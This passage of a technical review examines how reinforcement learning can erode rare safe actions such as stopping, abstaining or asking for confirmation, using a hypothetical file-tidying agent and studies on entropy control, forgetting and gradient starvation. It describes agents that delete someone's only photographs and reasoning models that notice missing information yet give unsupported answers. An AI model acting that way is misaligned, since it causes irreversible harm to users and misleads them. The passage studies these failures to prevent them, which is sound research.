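and multiplies entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$. When the decreases are three times as large, $\lambda$ is 0.5, so the increases count one and a half times and the decreases count half. This would strengthen a reward for "Wait" and weaken a penalty on it, but it would do the same for an unlikely nonsense word. Xu and colleagues report more stable entropy and better results than the methods they compared on six mathematics tests.

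Stable entropy doesn't guarantee good training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes one run without Clip-Cov that kept its entropy while its accuracy fluctuated. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. Clip-Cov slowed some entropy collapses but didn't prevent them.

### Protecting unlikely tokens with Lp-Reg

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) looks at individual words instead of total entropy. It calls words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" reasoning sparks, because they can start a new line of reasoning. Under GRPO, the low-probability uses of these words disappeared, and the model increasingly produced them only where they were already likely. Similarly, an agent could keep asking questions where that is routine but stop asking the occasional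 question elsewhere.

An entropy bonus didn't help. It made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" appear more often in mathematical reasoning, and performance collapsed even sooner than under plain GRPO. Huang and colleagues had noticed that among unlikely tokens, meaningful ones tend to have a higher probability than irrelevant ones. Their method, low-probability regularization (Lp-Reg), uses this difference in four steps:

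1. It sets a threshold at 2% of the probability of the likeliest token. If "Deleting" has 90%, the threshold is 1.8%.
2. It removes all tokens at or below the threshold as presumed noise and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. A "Wait" at 2% survives.
3. It looks for sampled tokens that survived the filter, received a negative advantage and belong to the least likely 0.5% or 1% of tokens in the batch, depending on the model.
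4. At those positions, it adds a KL penalty that grows as the policy gives less probability to tokens in the filtered distribution.

On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg reached an average accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics tests, 2.66 points above the best earlier method. With Lp-Reg, a 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, well past the point where many other entropy-control methods had collapsed.

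The filter uses the policy that generated the responses, so a safe option such as "Wait" that has already fallen to 1% counts as noise and gets no protection from the penalty. The penalty also looks weak in the single-state model. Its upward pull on the logit of "Wait" can't exceed the token's share of the filtered distribution, about 0.02, while an advantage of −1 pushes the logit down by almost 1. The single-state model doesn't explain the size of the reported benefit, which may depend on how a real network shares its weights across positions.

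### When the rare token is an error

Unlikely tokens can also be mistakes that training should not reinforce. A response may contain a wrong calculation or a stray word and still reach the correct answer, and GRPO then rewards the mistake along with the rest of the response. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in above-average responses from a small Qwen model. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they examined in the first 50 updates, so the problem persisted during training.

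Their method, TACO, reduces the reward for tokens that are unlikely given how certain the model is. For a sampled token with probability $p$, the risk score is

$$r = \log\alpha - \mathcal{H} - \log p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how many tokens count as risky. When $r$ is positive, the method multiplies the token's positive advantage by $1-\lambda(1-e^{-r})$, where $\lambda$ is here the maximum reduction. It leaves negative advantages unchanged. Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 28.6% under GRPO to 31.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 40.6% to 43.8% for one with 4 billion. Lou and colleagues also report that training stayed stable for longer.

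Lp-Reg softens penalties on unlikely tokens in failed responses, and TACO softens rewards for them in successful ones, so the two methods don't directly contradict each other. But TACO could harm a safe option. Suppose the agent finally writes "Wait" in a hazardous task and earns the reward for stopping. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, values chosen only for illustration, TACO would cut the credit for that token by about 35%, because it treats an unlikely token from a confident model as a likely error. The token would keep some credit, so the safe option could still recover, but more slowly.

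### From entropy to safety

These experiments tested mathematics, programming, science questions and instruction following. None measured a safety behaviour, such as refusing, abstaining, asking for confirmation or stopping. The closest result is on calibration, where Jin and colleagues found that training made a model assign higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses, and narrowed the gap between the two. This overconfidence was worse when entropy collapsed further. It could make a model less likely to stop when it is unsure, but they didn't test this.

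*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that self-checking and error correction tend to occur where entropy is high, which is some reason to expect a narrower policy to check itself less. But Hao and colleagues found that giving larger advantages to high-entropy tokens can speed up collapse once entropy is falling. A word such as "Wait" also isn't a safe action in itself, because an agent can write it, decide that the photographs look unimportant and delete them.

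Total entropy also doesn't show whether an agent is cautious. Before reinforcement learning, the entropy of the file-tidying agent's choice between proceeding and stopping averages 0.203 across all tasks. This entropy is zero for an agent that always proceeds, and also for the ideal agent, which stops in every hazardous task and no others. If the agent lost its needless stops but still had a 30% probability of stopping in each hazardous task, the average would be 0.006, which is hard to tell from zero on a chart.

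About 97% of the original entropy comes from ordinary tasks, where stopping is a nuisance. An entropy bonus could therefore restore the old average by bringing back needless questions, without making the agent any more likely to stop before it deletes the photographs.

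## Why rare hazardous states teach the policy so little

Stopping is the right action in only 1% of the file-tidying agent's tasks. Even if the agent stops often enough to earn the reward there, those tasks contribute little to each update, and the other 99% change the same network.

### How much each state counts

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes the average reward over prompts. If state $s$ makes up a share $d(s)$ of the states in training, the expected reward and its gradient are

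$$J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a), \qquad \nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a|s)$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in that state. The share $d(s)$ multiplies everything a state contributes. At the start of training, a hazardous task on its own would raise the logit of stopping at a rate of 0.21, but with a share of 1% the rate is 0.0021. Ordinary tasks lower the logit of stopping at a rate of 0.047, which is 22 times as much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation increases the ratio to 47, because rewards initially vary less in ordinary tasks than in hazardous ones.

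For an agent that acts over many steps, $d(s)$ is how often the policy reaches the state, so $d(s)$ changes as training changes the policy. Suppose the agent can recognize the photographs only after opening the folder, and it opens one folder in ten. The state where it could knowingly stop then has a share of 0.1% instead of 1%, and the share falls further if training makes the agent open fewer folders.

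A batch of 128 prompts contains 1.28 hazardous ones on average, and 28% of batches contain none. With eight rollouts per prompt, the number of groups that can reinforce stopping depends on how often the agent still stops:

| Probability of stopping in a hazardous task | Hazardous groups with a stop, per batch | One such group every |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | batch, roughly |
| 5% | 0.43 | 2 to 3 batches |
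| 0.5% | 0.05 | 20 batches |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 98 batches |

The same batch contains about 127 ordinary tasks. When the agent stops in 5% of its attempts at these tasks, about 43 of their groups include a stop, and training penalizes it.

### One network for both kinds of task

If the policy stored a separate probability for every state, penalties in ordinary tasks would have no effect on hazardous ones. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts. Nguyen and colleagues derive how an update on response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the probability of another response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

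$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y|x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y'|x')$$

The dot product measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same direction. If deleting junk and deleting photographs depend on similar weights in the same direction, rewarding one makes the other more likely.

A two-parameter model shows how much damage this can do. Let the log-odds of stopping be $b$ in an ordinary task and $b+w$ in a hazardous one, so $b$ is general caution and $w$ is the extra caution a hazard triggers. The starting rates of 5% and 30% correspond to $b=-2.94$ and $w=2.10$. The table compares this agent with one that shares no parameters between the two kinds of task. Both follow the exact gradient, and time is in the same units as before.

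| Time | Stops in ordinary tasks | Stops in hazardous tasks, shared $b$ | Stops in hazardous tasks, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 99% |

Both agents receive a full point for every useful stop, but with a shared $b$, the penalties from ordinary tasks lower the probability of stopping in hazardous tasks much faster than the rewards raise it. The exact gradient reverses the decline only after more than 200,000 units, when the probability has fallen to about 0.03%. With eight rollouts per prompt, only about one batch in 300 would then contain a useful stop. These numbers depend on $w$ learning no faster than $b$. The probability would fall less in a network that already represents hazards strongly and separately.

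Experiments on mathematics problems show that such interference also occurs in language models. Nguyen and colleagues had three models answer training problems before RLVR and then tracked the probability of those answers. As training went on, each update changed the probabilities of answers outside its batch more strongly and increasingly lowered those of correct answers. Clipping hardly helped, as the size of probability changes stayed stable within the training batch but kept growing for answers outside it.

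The effect can also be large between closely related problems. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes retraining a model with 8 billion parameters on a single problem. Its successes on that problem rose from 11 to 16 out of 16, but its successes on a family of related problems it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a second, broader subject domain typically lowers performance on the first.

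Easy tasks can also slow learning on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding 256 problems it solved about 30% of the time sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the number it could solve then levelled off lower than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Adding problems it solved 60% of the time was worse still. When they trained on just one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed success on the hard one, while an equally easy but closely related one did less harm. They call this ray interference, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning for when a policy keeps improving where it already earns reward and progress elsewhere stalls.

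For the file-tidying agent, the ordinary tasks are the easy ones. But the agent initially stops in 30% of hazardous tasks, whereas the hard problems in this experiment had almost no successful rollouts at the start. Similarity between tasks may also hurt the agent, because two folders that look alike may require opposite actions, while two mathematics problems can share a useful method.

Shared weights can also spread caution. When Shi and colleagues rewarded refusals in mathematics, the refusals carried over to unanswerable factual questions. Whether shared weights spread caution or proceeding depends on which action the common tasks reward, and in the example they reward proceeding.

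### Agents that avoid a catastrophe and forget it

In the file-tidying example, how often the agent meets a hazard depends on its users. In many games and control tasks, it depends on the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that learns to avoid a danger also removes it from the training data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens after that. The title refers to Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must roll the same boulder uphill forever.

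Unlike policy-gradient methods, a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the total future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It trains on a buffer of past experience. Once the agent avoids catastrophes, they become a vanishing share of the buffer, and further training on safe states can change the estimates for dangerous ones. The agent then returns to the catastrophe, relearns to avoid it and forgets again. A larger penalty for the catastrophe doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the experience.

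Lipton and colleagues designed a simple game, *Adventure Seeker*, to demonstrate the problem. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, with some random noise. The reward is the player's height, which increases to the right, but the game ends if the player falls off either edge. The best policy is to move right when the player's position is below some threshold and left when it is above. A DQN found a good policy quickly, but after more training it always moved right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy never drops the pole.

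Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network $F(s)$ that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next $k$ steps:

1. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm stores the $k$ states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of that game in a safe buffer.
2. It trains the fear network on equal numbers of states from the two buffers, however rare catastrophes have become.
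3. It subtracts the predicted danger from the value that the DQN learns to estimate:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the network's estimate of future reward, and $\lambda$ the strength of the fear. Because catastrophes are infrequent, the algorithm can keep all the dangerous states.

In *Adventure Seeker*, with $k=5$ and $\lambda=40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games. In Cart-Pole, $k=5$ was not always enough. In unsuccessful runs, the fear network gave a warning only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers raised $k$ to 20. Agents with intrinsic fear then far outperformed plain DQNs.

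They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the reward in all three. In *Asteroids*, the agent also lost fewer lives. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the plain DQN never scored within the time limit, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In *Seaquest*, the agent lost about as many lives as it did without intrinsic fear, and the researchers suspect that it traded some safety for points.

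Two theorems limit how much reward the agent gives up because of the fear penalty, but neither guarantees that it will have fewer catastrophes. The first assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best policy enters danger states with probability at most $\epsilon$. The policy that is optimal under the penalty from a perfect fear network then earns at most $\lambda\epsilon$ less average reward than the best policy. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with the $\lambda$ of 0.5 used in the Atari games. With the $\lambda$ of 40 used in *Adventure Seeker*, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. The second theorem covers errors in the fear network. The reward lost to these errors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

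Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophic states more often without a fear network, but did no better than the plain DQN. They conclude that the algorithm needs to learn about the danger zone before the catastrophe, probably because no decision can prevent the fall once the player is falling.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for catastrophes in training. Their agent stores a few image sequences of danger supplied by a "parent" and receives a negative reward when its own situation resembles them. In a simulated walk along a pavement, it learned to avoid deadly states that give no feedback of their own. Changing the threshold at which the fear response starts produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to anxiety disorders. In the file-tidying agent, the equivalent would be needless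 questions.

The curse in its original form doesn't apply to an agent that meets hazards at a fixed rate. If the file-tidying agent stops before every photo collection, it still sees those folders and earns the reward for stopping. The curse could apply to an agent that learns to leave unfamiliar folders alone and so gets no more practice deciding what to do with them.

### Skills lost before the agent needs them

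A policy can also lose a skill because training reaches the relevant states too late. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into CLOSE states, which the agent visits from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the CLOSE ones. If a pretrained agent performs well in FAR states, training on CLOSE states can destroy that ability before the agent reaches the FAR ones.

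Their smallest example resembles the model with $b$ and $w$. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then walks back left. Its policy has one weight, which multiplies a signal for the current phase, and one bias, which acts the same way in both phases. The agent started with a policy trained only on the walk back. When the signal was weak, this policy relied mostly on the bias, so learning to walk right made it forget how to walk left. A stronger signal reduced the forgetting, and a longer walk to the apple increased it.

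They then tested games and simulated robots. In NetHack, a game of exploring randomly generated dungeons, they started with a network trained to imitate AutoAscend, a rule-based program and the best NetHack bot at the time. This network rarely got past the first level, so early in fine-tuning it seldom used its skills for later levels. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games per trained agent, except for the original imitation network, whose score comes from earlier work.

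| NetHack agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 647 |
| Same, with a penalty on changing important weights | 3,976 |
| Same, with replay of AutoAscend's games | 7,610 |
| Same, with distillation on the agent's own games | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed most of what the agent had learned by imitation and left it slightly worse than one trained from scratch. The methods in the last three rows add a second training objective. The weight penalty (elastic weight consolidation) discourages changes to the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy. Replay trains the agent to keep choosing the right actions in stored states, and distillation keeps it close to the pretrained policy in the states it currently visits.

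Distillation gave the best score overall, but replay was better at preserving a rare skill. Some NetHack levels contain Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent doesn't reach early in fine-tuning. Distillation struggled to preserve the ability to solve it because the agent's own games contained no Sokoban levels at first. Replay used AutoAscend's games, which did contain them, so the agent kept training on the puzzle. Distillation on the agent's own tasks would have the same weakness for rare hazards, because a hazardous state with a share of 1% would also contribute only 1% of the distillation data.

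In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with traps and keys, an agent first trained from the seventh room onward and then played from the first. Its success rate in the seventh room fell sharply while it learned the earlier rooms. The success rate started to recover after 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again, but didn't return to its original level. With replay or the weight penalty, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout. Replay prevented the loss in most of the other rooms tested, but not in Room 14.

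The robot experiment measured how the loss grows with delay. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The researchers had already trained it on the last two tasks until it always succeeded. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate on those two fell to zero before it learned the first two, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. With replay, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time.

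Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how many unfamiliar tasks came before the two familiar ones. They measured the pretrained arm's advantage over an arm trained from scratch on the familiar tasks, as a percentage of the largest possible advantage. With one unfamiliar task first, plain fine-tuning achieved 18% and 28% on the two familiar tasks, and with four it achieved almost nothing. Replay achieved at least 92% in every case. When the familiar tasks came first, the arm didn't forget them at all.

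These experiments used games and control tasks, and none of the models had more than a billion parameters. The file-tidying agent's hazards are also spread evenly through training instead of arriving late. But the cause is the same in both cases, because most updates come from states where the skill isn't needed. Late hazards can also occur in language-model agents, since an agent that at first fails most long tasks will rarely reach the final step at which it should ask for confirmation.

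### Replaying rare states

One response is to train on more hazardous tasks. In the model with $b$ and $w$, making about 10% of training tasks hazardous is enough to keep the probability of stopping in them from falling at all. At 5%, that probability dips from 30% to about 20% and then recovers, while at 1% it falls below 0.1% before recovering. The threshold depends on the starting probabilities, but the sharp difference resembles the one Shi and colleagues found between shares of 1% and 10%.

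Oversampling works this way only if training doesn't correct for it. *FIRE* (2022) trains a system to move computing tasks between servers that occasionally fail. It simulates failures more often than they really occur, then multiplies each update by the real probability divided by the simulated one. If hazardous tasks made up 10% of the file-tidying agent's batches instead of their real 1%, this rule would count each one as a tenth. The agent would see a useful stop ten times as often, which makes the estimate less erratic, but the average update would stay the same. Without the correction, training optimizes for a world with more hazards, which may be what developers want when an error on a hazardous task does more harm than a needless question.

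Replay can also use stored answers instead of fresh rollouts, as in the robot experiment. The researchers normally stored 10,000 examples from the familiar tasks, but 100 were enough to maintain good performance, although performance dropped more at the beginning. A developer could probably store a few hundred hazardous folders just as easily. But Wołczyk and colleagues warn that keeping a poor pretrained policy prevents improvement. Replaying the answers of an agent that stops in 30% of hazardous tasks would keep it near 30%, so every stored answer should show the agent stopping.

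Nguyen and colleagues propose SELF, a method that selects tasks by difficulty. It trains only on problems that the model fails when it always picks the most likely token, and it penalizes the model for abandoning its original answers. On the Minerva test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SELF solved 71.7% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 60.7% after GRPO and 66.9% before training. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same with SELF as with GRPO. The file-tidying agent's most likely action is always to proceed, which succeeds in every ordinary task and fails in every hazardous one. SELF would therefore train the agent only on hazardous tasks at first, and would bring back an ordinary task if stopping became the most likely action there.

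Adding more hazardous tasks doesn't help if the agent almost never stops in them. If it stops in one of every 100,000 hazardous tasks, only about one batch in a thousand would contain a stop, even with 10% hazardous tasks in each batch. Qu and colleagues address the equivalent problem in mathematics by adding the beginning of a human solution to half of the hard prompts. The model can then reach a correct answer and earn a reward, and part of what it learns carries over to the prompts without help. Less carried over when they told the model not to restate the human solution. For an agent, the hint could be a note that the folder contains the only copy of some photographs, but nobody has shown that stopping would carry over to folders without the note.

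Another option is to use a method that doesn't rely on gradients. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) simulated an agent that had to find one of the few partners willing to cooperate. They found that rare opportunities hampered a policy-gradient method but not an evolution strategy, which tries variants of a policy and keeps those with better total scores. However, the rare event in their task supplied the episode's only positive reward, while the file-tidying agent's total score hardly depends on its caution. Selecting variants by that score would therefore be an unreliable way to preserve the agent's caution.

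### A computer-use agent after reinforcement learning

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a language-model agent that operates a desktop computer. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 of working around a hazard such as a fake website, and 81 of refusing. They then trained it with GRPO on ordinary tasks only.

| | Tasks completed (OSWorld) | Attacks avoided (OS-BLIND) |
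|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The agent kept nearly all of its attack avoidance, even though none of the reinforcement learning tasks required it. Interference doesn't always erase caution, at least with a training run this short and a learning rate this small. Leaving the 81 refusals out of supervised fine-tuning reduced attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%, so a few examples had a large effect.

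The measure counts every unsuccessful attack, whether the agent refused, worked around the danger or failed the task. The total could therefore stay almost the same even if these other outcomes replaced deliberate refusals. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a safe action is rare but rewarded, because the reinforcement learning stage contained no hazards and never rewarded refusal. To test the effect of rarity, researchers would need to train several copies of an agent with the same reward for stopping, vary only the share of hazardous tasks, and measure how often each copy stops in those tasks at each checkpoint.

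## Gradient starvation and the cue for caution

To stop in the right places, the file-tidying agent needs a cue that distinguishes the only copy of someone's photographs from a folder of junk. Training can fail to teach the cue, or it can leave the agent able to recognize the cue but unlikely to act on it. Gradient starvation, which researchers established in supervised classification, is a reason to worry about the first failure.

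### How a common feature starves a rare one

A classifier that chooses between two classes has a margin $m$ on each example, which is positive when it favours the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient that raises the margin has the size

$$1-\sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. It scales the learning of every feature in the example, so if one feature has pushed the margin to 5, the model learns any other feature from that example about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

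Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect and calculated how it depends on frequency. In their setup, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction $f$ of them also contains a second. Both features identify the class perfectly. If training stops once the network is $1-\delta$ confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most

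$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-f \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\big)}$$

| Share of examples with the rarer feature | Limit if training stops at 99% confidence | Limit if training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

The limit is 72% because the rarer feature only ever appears beside one that already determines the answer. Rarity alone doesn't explain these low limits. If the feature appeared just as rarely but in examples of its own, a plain logistic model would reach about 99.9% confidence from it in the time it takes to reach 99.99% from the common feature.

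The proof makes strong assumptions, including that a straight boundary separates the classes and that the two classes initially activate different neurons. An experiment with photographs of cats and dogs gave a similar result. The researchers brightened the dogs and darkened the cats, and the network then classified both the training pictures and new altered pictures perfectly. On unaltered pictures it scored 43.2%, no better than guessing. Brightness was both more common and easier to learn than whiskers, so the experiment doesn't show how much frequency contributed.

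Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a general definition. They decompose what a network can learn into features with strengths $s_i$, and write $z_j^*$ for the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

which means that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. Their theorem shows that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two overlap slightly in the same examples. It applies to a network simplified to be linear in its weights, with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

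### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty balances the loss on an example at a margin of about 3.4. The common feature can no longer drive the margin up indefinitely, so other features can grow.

The researchers tested spectral decoupling on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. A network with ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test, one with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. The network with spectral decoupling still used colour, but it had also learned the shapes. The researchers chose the settings with access to the test data, so the 68.4% score is optimistic.

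A second experiment resembles the file-tidying agent more closely. The task was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training set. A variant of spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also be useful, since ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting when the common feature is reliable in both training and use.

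### What changes in reinforcement learning

In the 2018 theorem, both features support the same answer, but in a hazardous task they conflict. The general look of a tidying job favours proceeding, while the irreplaceable photographs favour stopping. Supervised learning wouldn't starve the rare cue here, because the hazardous example produces a large gradient when the model confidently proceeds. At a margin of −5, the factor scaling that gradient is 0.9933, so the gradient is nearly as strong as it can be.

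The policy gradient behaves differently. If only the correct action earns a reward of 1 and the policy chooses it with probability $\pi = \sigma(m)$, the factor is $\pi(1-\pi)$:

| Margin of the correct action | Its probability | Factor in supervised learning | Factor in the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |

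The policy gradient therefore nearly vanishes on tasks the agent almost always gets wrong, as well as on those it has mastered. As in the softmax gradient derived earlier, the extra factor of $\pi$ arises because the policy generates its own training data. Small groups of rollouts often contain no stop.

Starvation in its original sense could still occur among hazardous tasks. Suppose that almost every irreplaceable folder in training triggers a backup warning. The agent could learn to stop at the warning, and once it did so reliably, it would gain little further reward from learning what makes a folder irreplaceable. It might then delete irreplaceable photographs when no warning appears. This is an inference from the classification results, which are for networks that learn their features from scratch. A pretrained language model may already represent both the warning and the irreversibility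 of deletion, so reinforcement learning would mainly have to connect irreversibility to stopping.

Spectral decoupling has no established counterpart here either. In the two-action model, a penalty of the same form with $\lambda = 0.01$ would keep the probability of an unrewarded stop at about 3.5% instead of letting it vanish. But it would do the same in ordinary tasks, which is also the weakness of an entropy bonus.

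### Ray interference

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied what the extra $\pi$ does when several situations share parameters. Their smallest model has two situations, each with a different correct action. Each situation has a weight of its own, and both share a bias toward one of the actions. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of acting correctly, the exact policy gradient gives

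$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad u_k = J_k(1-J_k)$$

and the same equation for $J_2$ with the indices swapped. The first term is what the policy learns from the situation itself, and the second is interference from the other one. When $J_1$ is low, the interference can be larger, so $J_1$ falls while $J_2$ improves. The interference fades as $J_2$ approaches 1, but by then $J_1$ may be so low that it hardly moves. At $J_1 = 0.01$ the first term is 0.0002, compared with 0.125 at $J_1 = 0.5$. Average performance stays on a plateau until $J_1$ finally recovers.

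Supervised learning produces no plateau in this model, even though its interference is just as strong. When the policy learned from its own actions, a fifth of the simulated runs that started from low performance crossed an extremely flat plateau. Giving each situation its own network removed these plateaus, and so did choosing actions at random during training. With eight situations, the policy tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

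Schaul and colleagues also found that mixing in 10% random actions keeps the learning signal from vanishing when performance is low. An agent that stops in 0.7% of hazardous tasks would then stop in 5.6% of its training attempts. This is hard to do with a language model, because random tokens rarely form a sensible question.

The experiments used these simple models, and the researchers argue by analogy that larger systems have the same problem. They also note that plateaus do not always occur in deep reinforcement learning. The later experiment by Qu and colleagues, in which easy mathematics problems slowed progress on hard ones, is closer to the case of language models, but it involved solving problems rather than recognizing a hazard.

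The simple model separates the cue from the action. The policy receives each situation as a distinct input, so it always has a perfect cue, but it can still take the wrong action for most of training.

### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can look for the cue separately. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) had a language model check each sentence of this reasoning for a statement that information was missing. On unanswerable questions, the first such statement came within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning. The models then kept reasoning and often gave a definite answer. The prompt had warned them that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed, so the result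 doesn't show how readily they would notice without a hint.

The models Liu and colleagues tested could often explain why a question had no answer, but the one that abstained least gave an unsupported answer to 28% of the unanswerable problems and ran out of its 10,000-token budget on another 55%. The researchers interrupted unfinished attempts like these wherever the model had written "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. Across all the models, at least one interruption produced a correct abstention in more than half of the cases.

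Their request for an explanation was leading, because it told the model that the problem was unanswerable. The classifiers they trained on internal activations avoid this objection, but a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use to choose its answer.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured both steps on the same questions. A language model, which they validated against human annotators, judged whether the reasoning recognized the missing information and whether the final answer abstained. They trained two models with GRPO on data that included questions with missing premises. Abstention rose from 21.1% to 63.6% in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and from 18.6% to 52.7% in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The trained models recognized the gap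 in 77.8% and 64.7% of cases. If every abstention followed a recognition, the questions divide as follows:

| After training | Abstained | Noticed the gap but didn't abstain | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 63.6% | 14.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |

On this reading, most of the remaining failures were failures to detect the cue. Recognition had also improved during training, so the cue was not fully available, or at least not fully written out, before training. There is solid evidence that models detect the cue and answer anyway, but this explains only part of their failure to abstain.

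None of these studies followed one model through reinforcement learning that removed its abstentions. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest, by comparing reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions from the same families. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining. They attribute the difference to reasoning training, but the versions can differ in other ways, and the distilled DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The results make it plausible, but don't establish, that reinforcement learning weakens the link between cue and action while leaving much of the cue in place.

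### Getting models to act on the cue

In the intervention by Liu and colleagues, a classifier reads the model's activations at the end of each stretch of reasoning. When it estimates that the question is probably unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction not to assume missing facts and pushes the model to finish. This raised the abstention rate to between 61% and 78% in the five models. In the model that had abstained least, at 17%, the instruction alone raised the rate to 43% and the early finish alone raised it to 26%. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction also produced more invented answers, so these models needed both an instruction that favored abstaining and less time to reason their way to an answer instead.

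Tsvilodub and colleagues used GRPO instead, with a reward they call SURE:

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a warranted abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the index of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If the model never mentions any, the last term is zero. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains after 40 sentences, the reward is 0.625. If it abstains after 12 sentences instead, the reward is 0.92.

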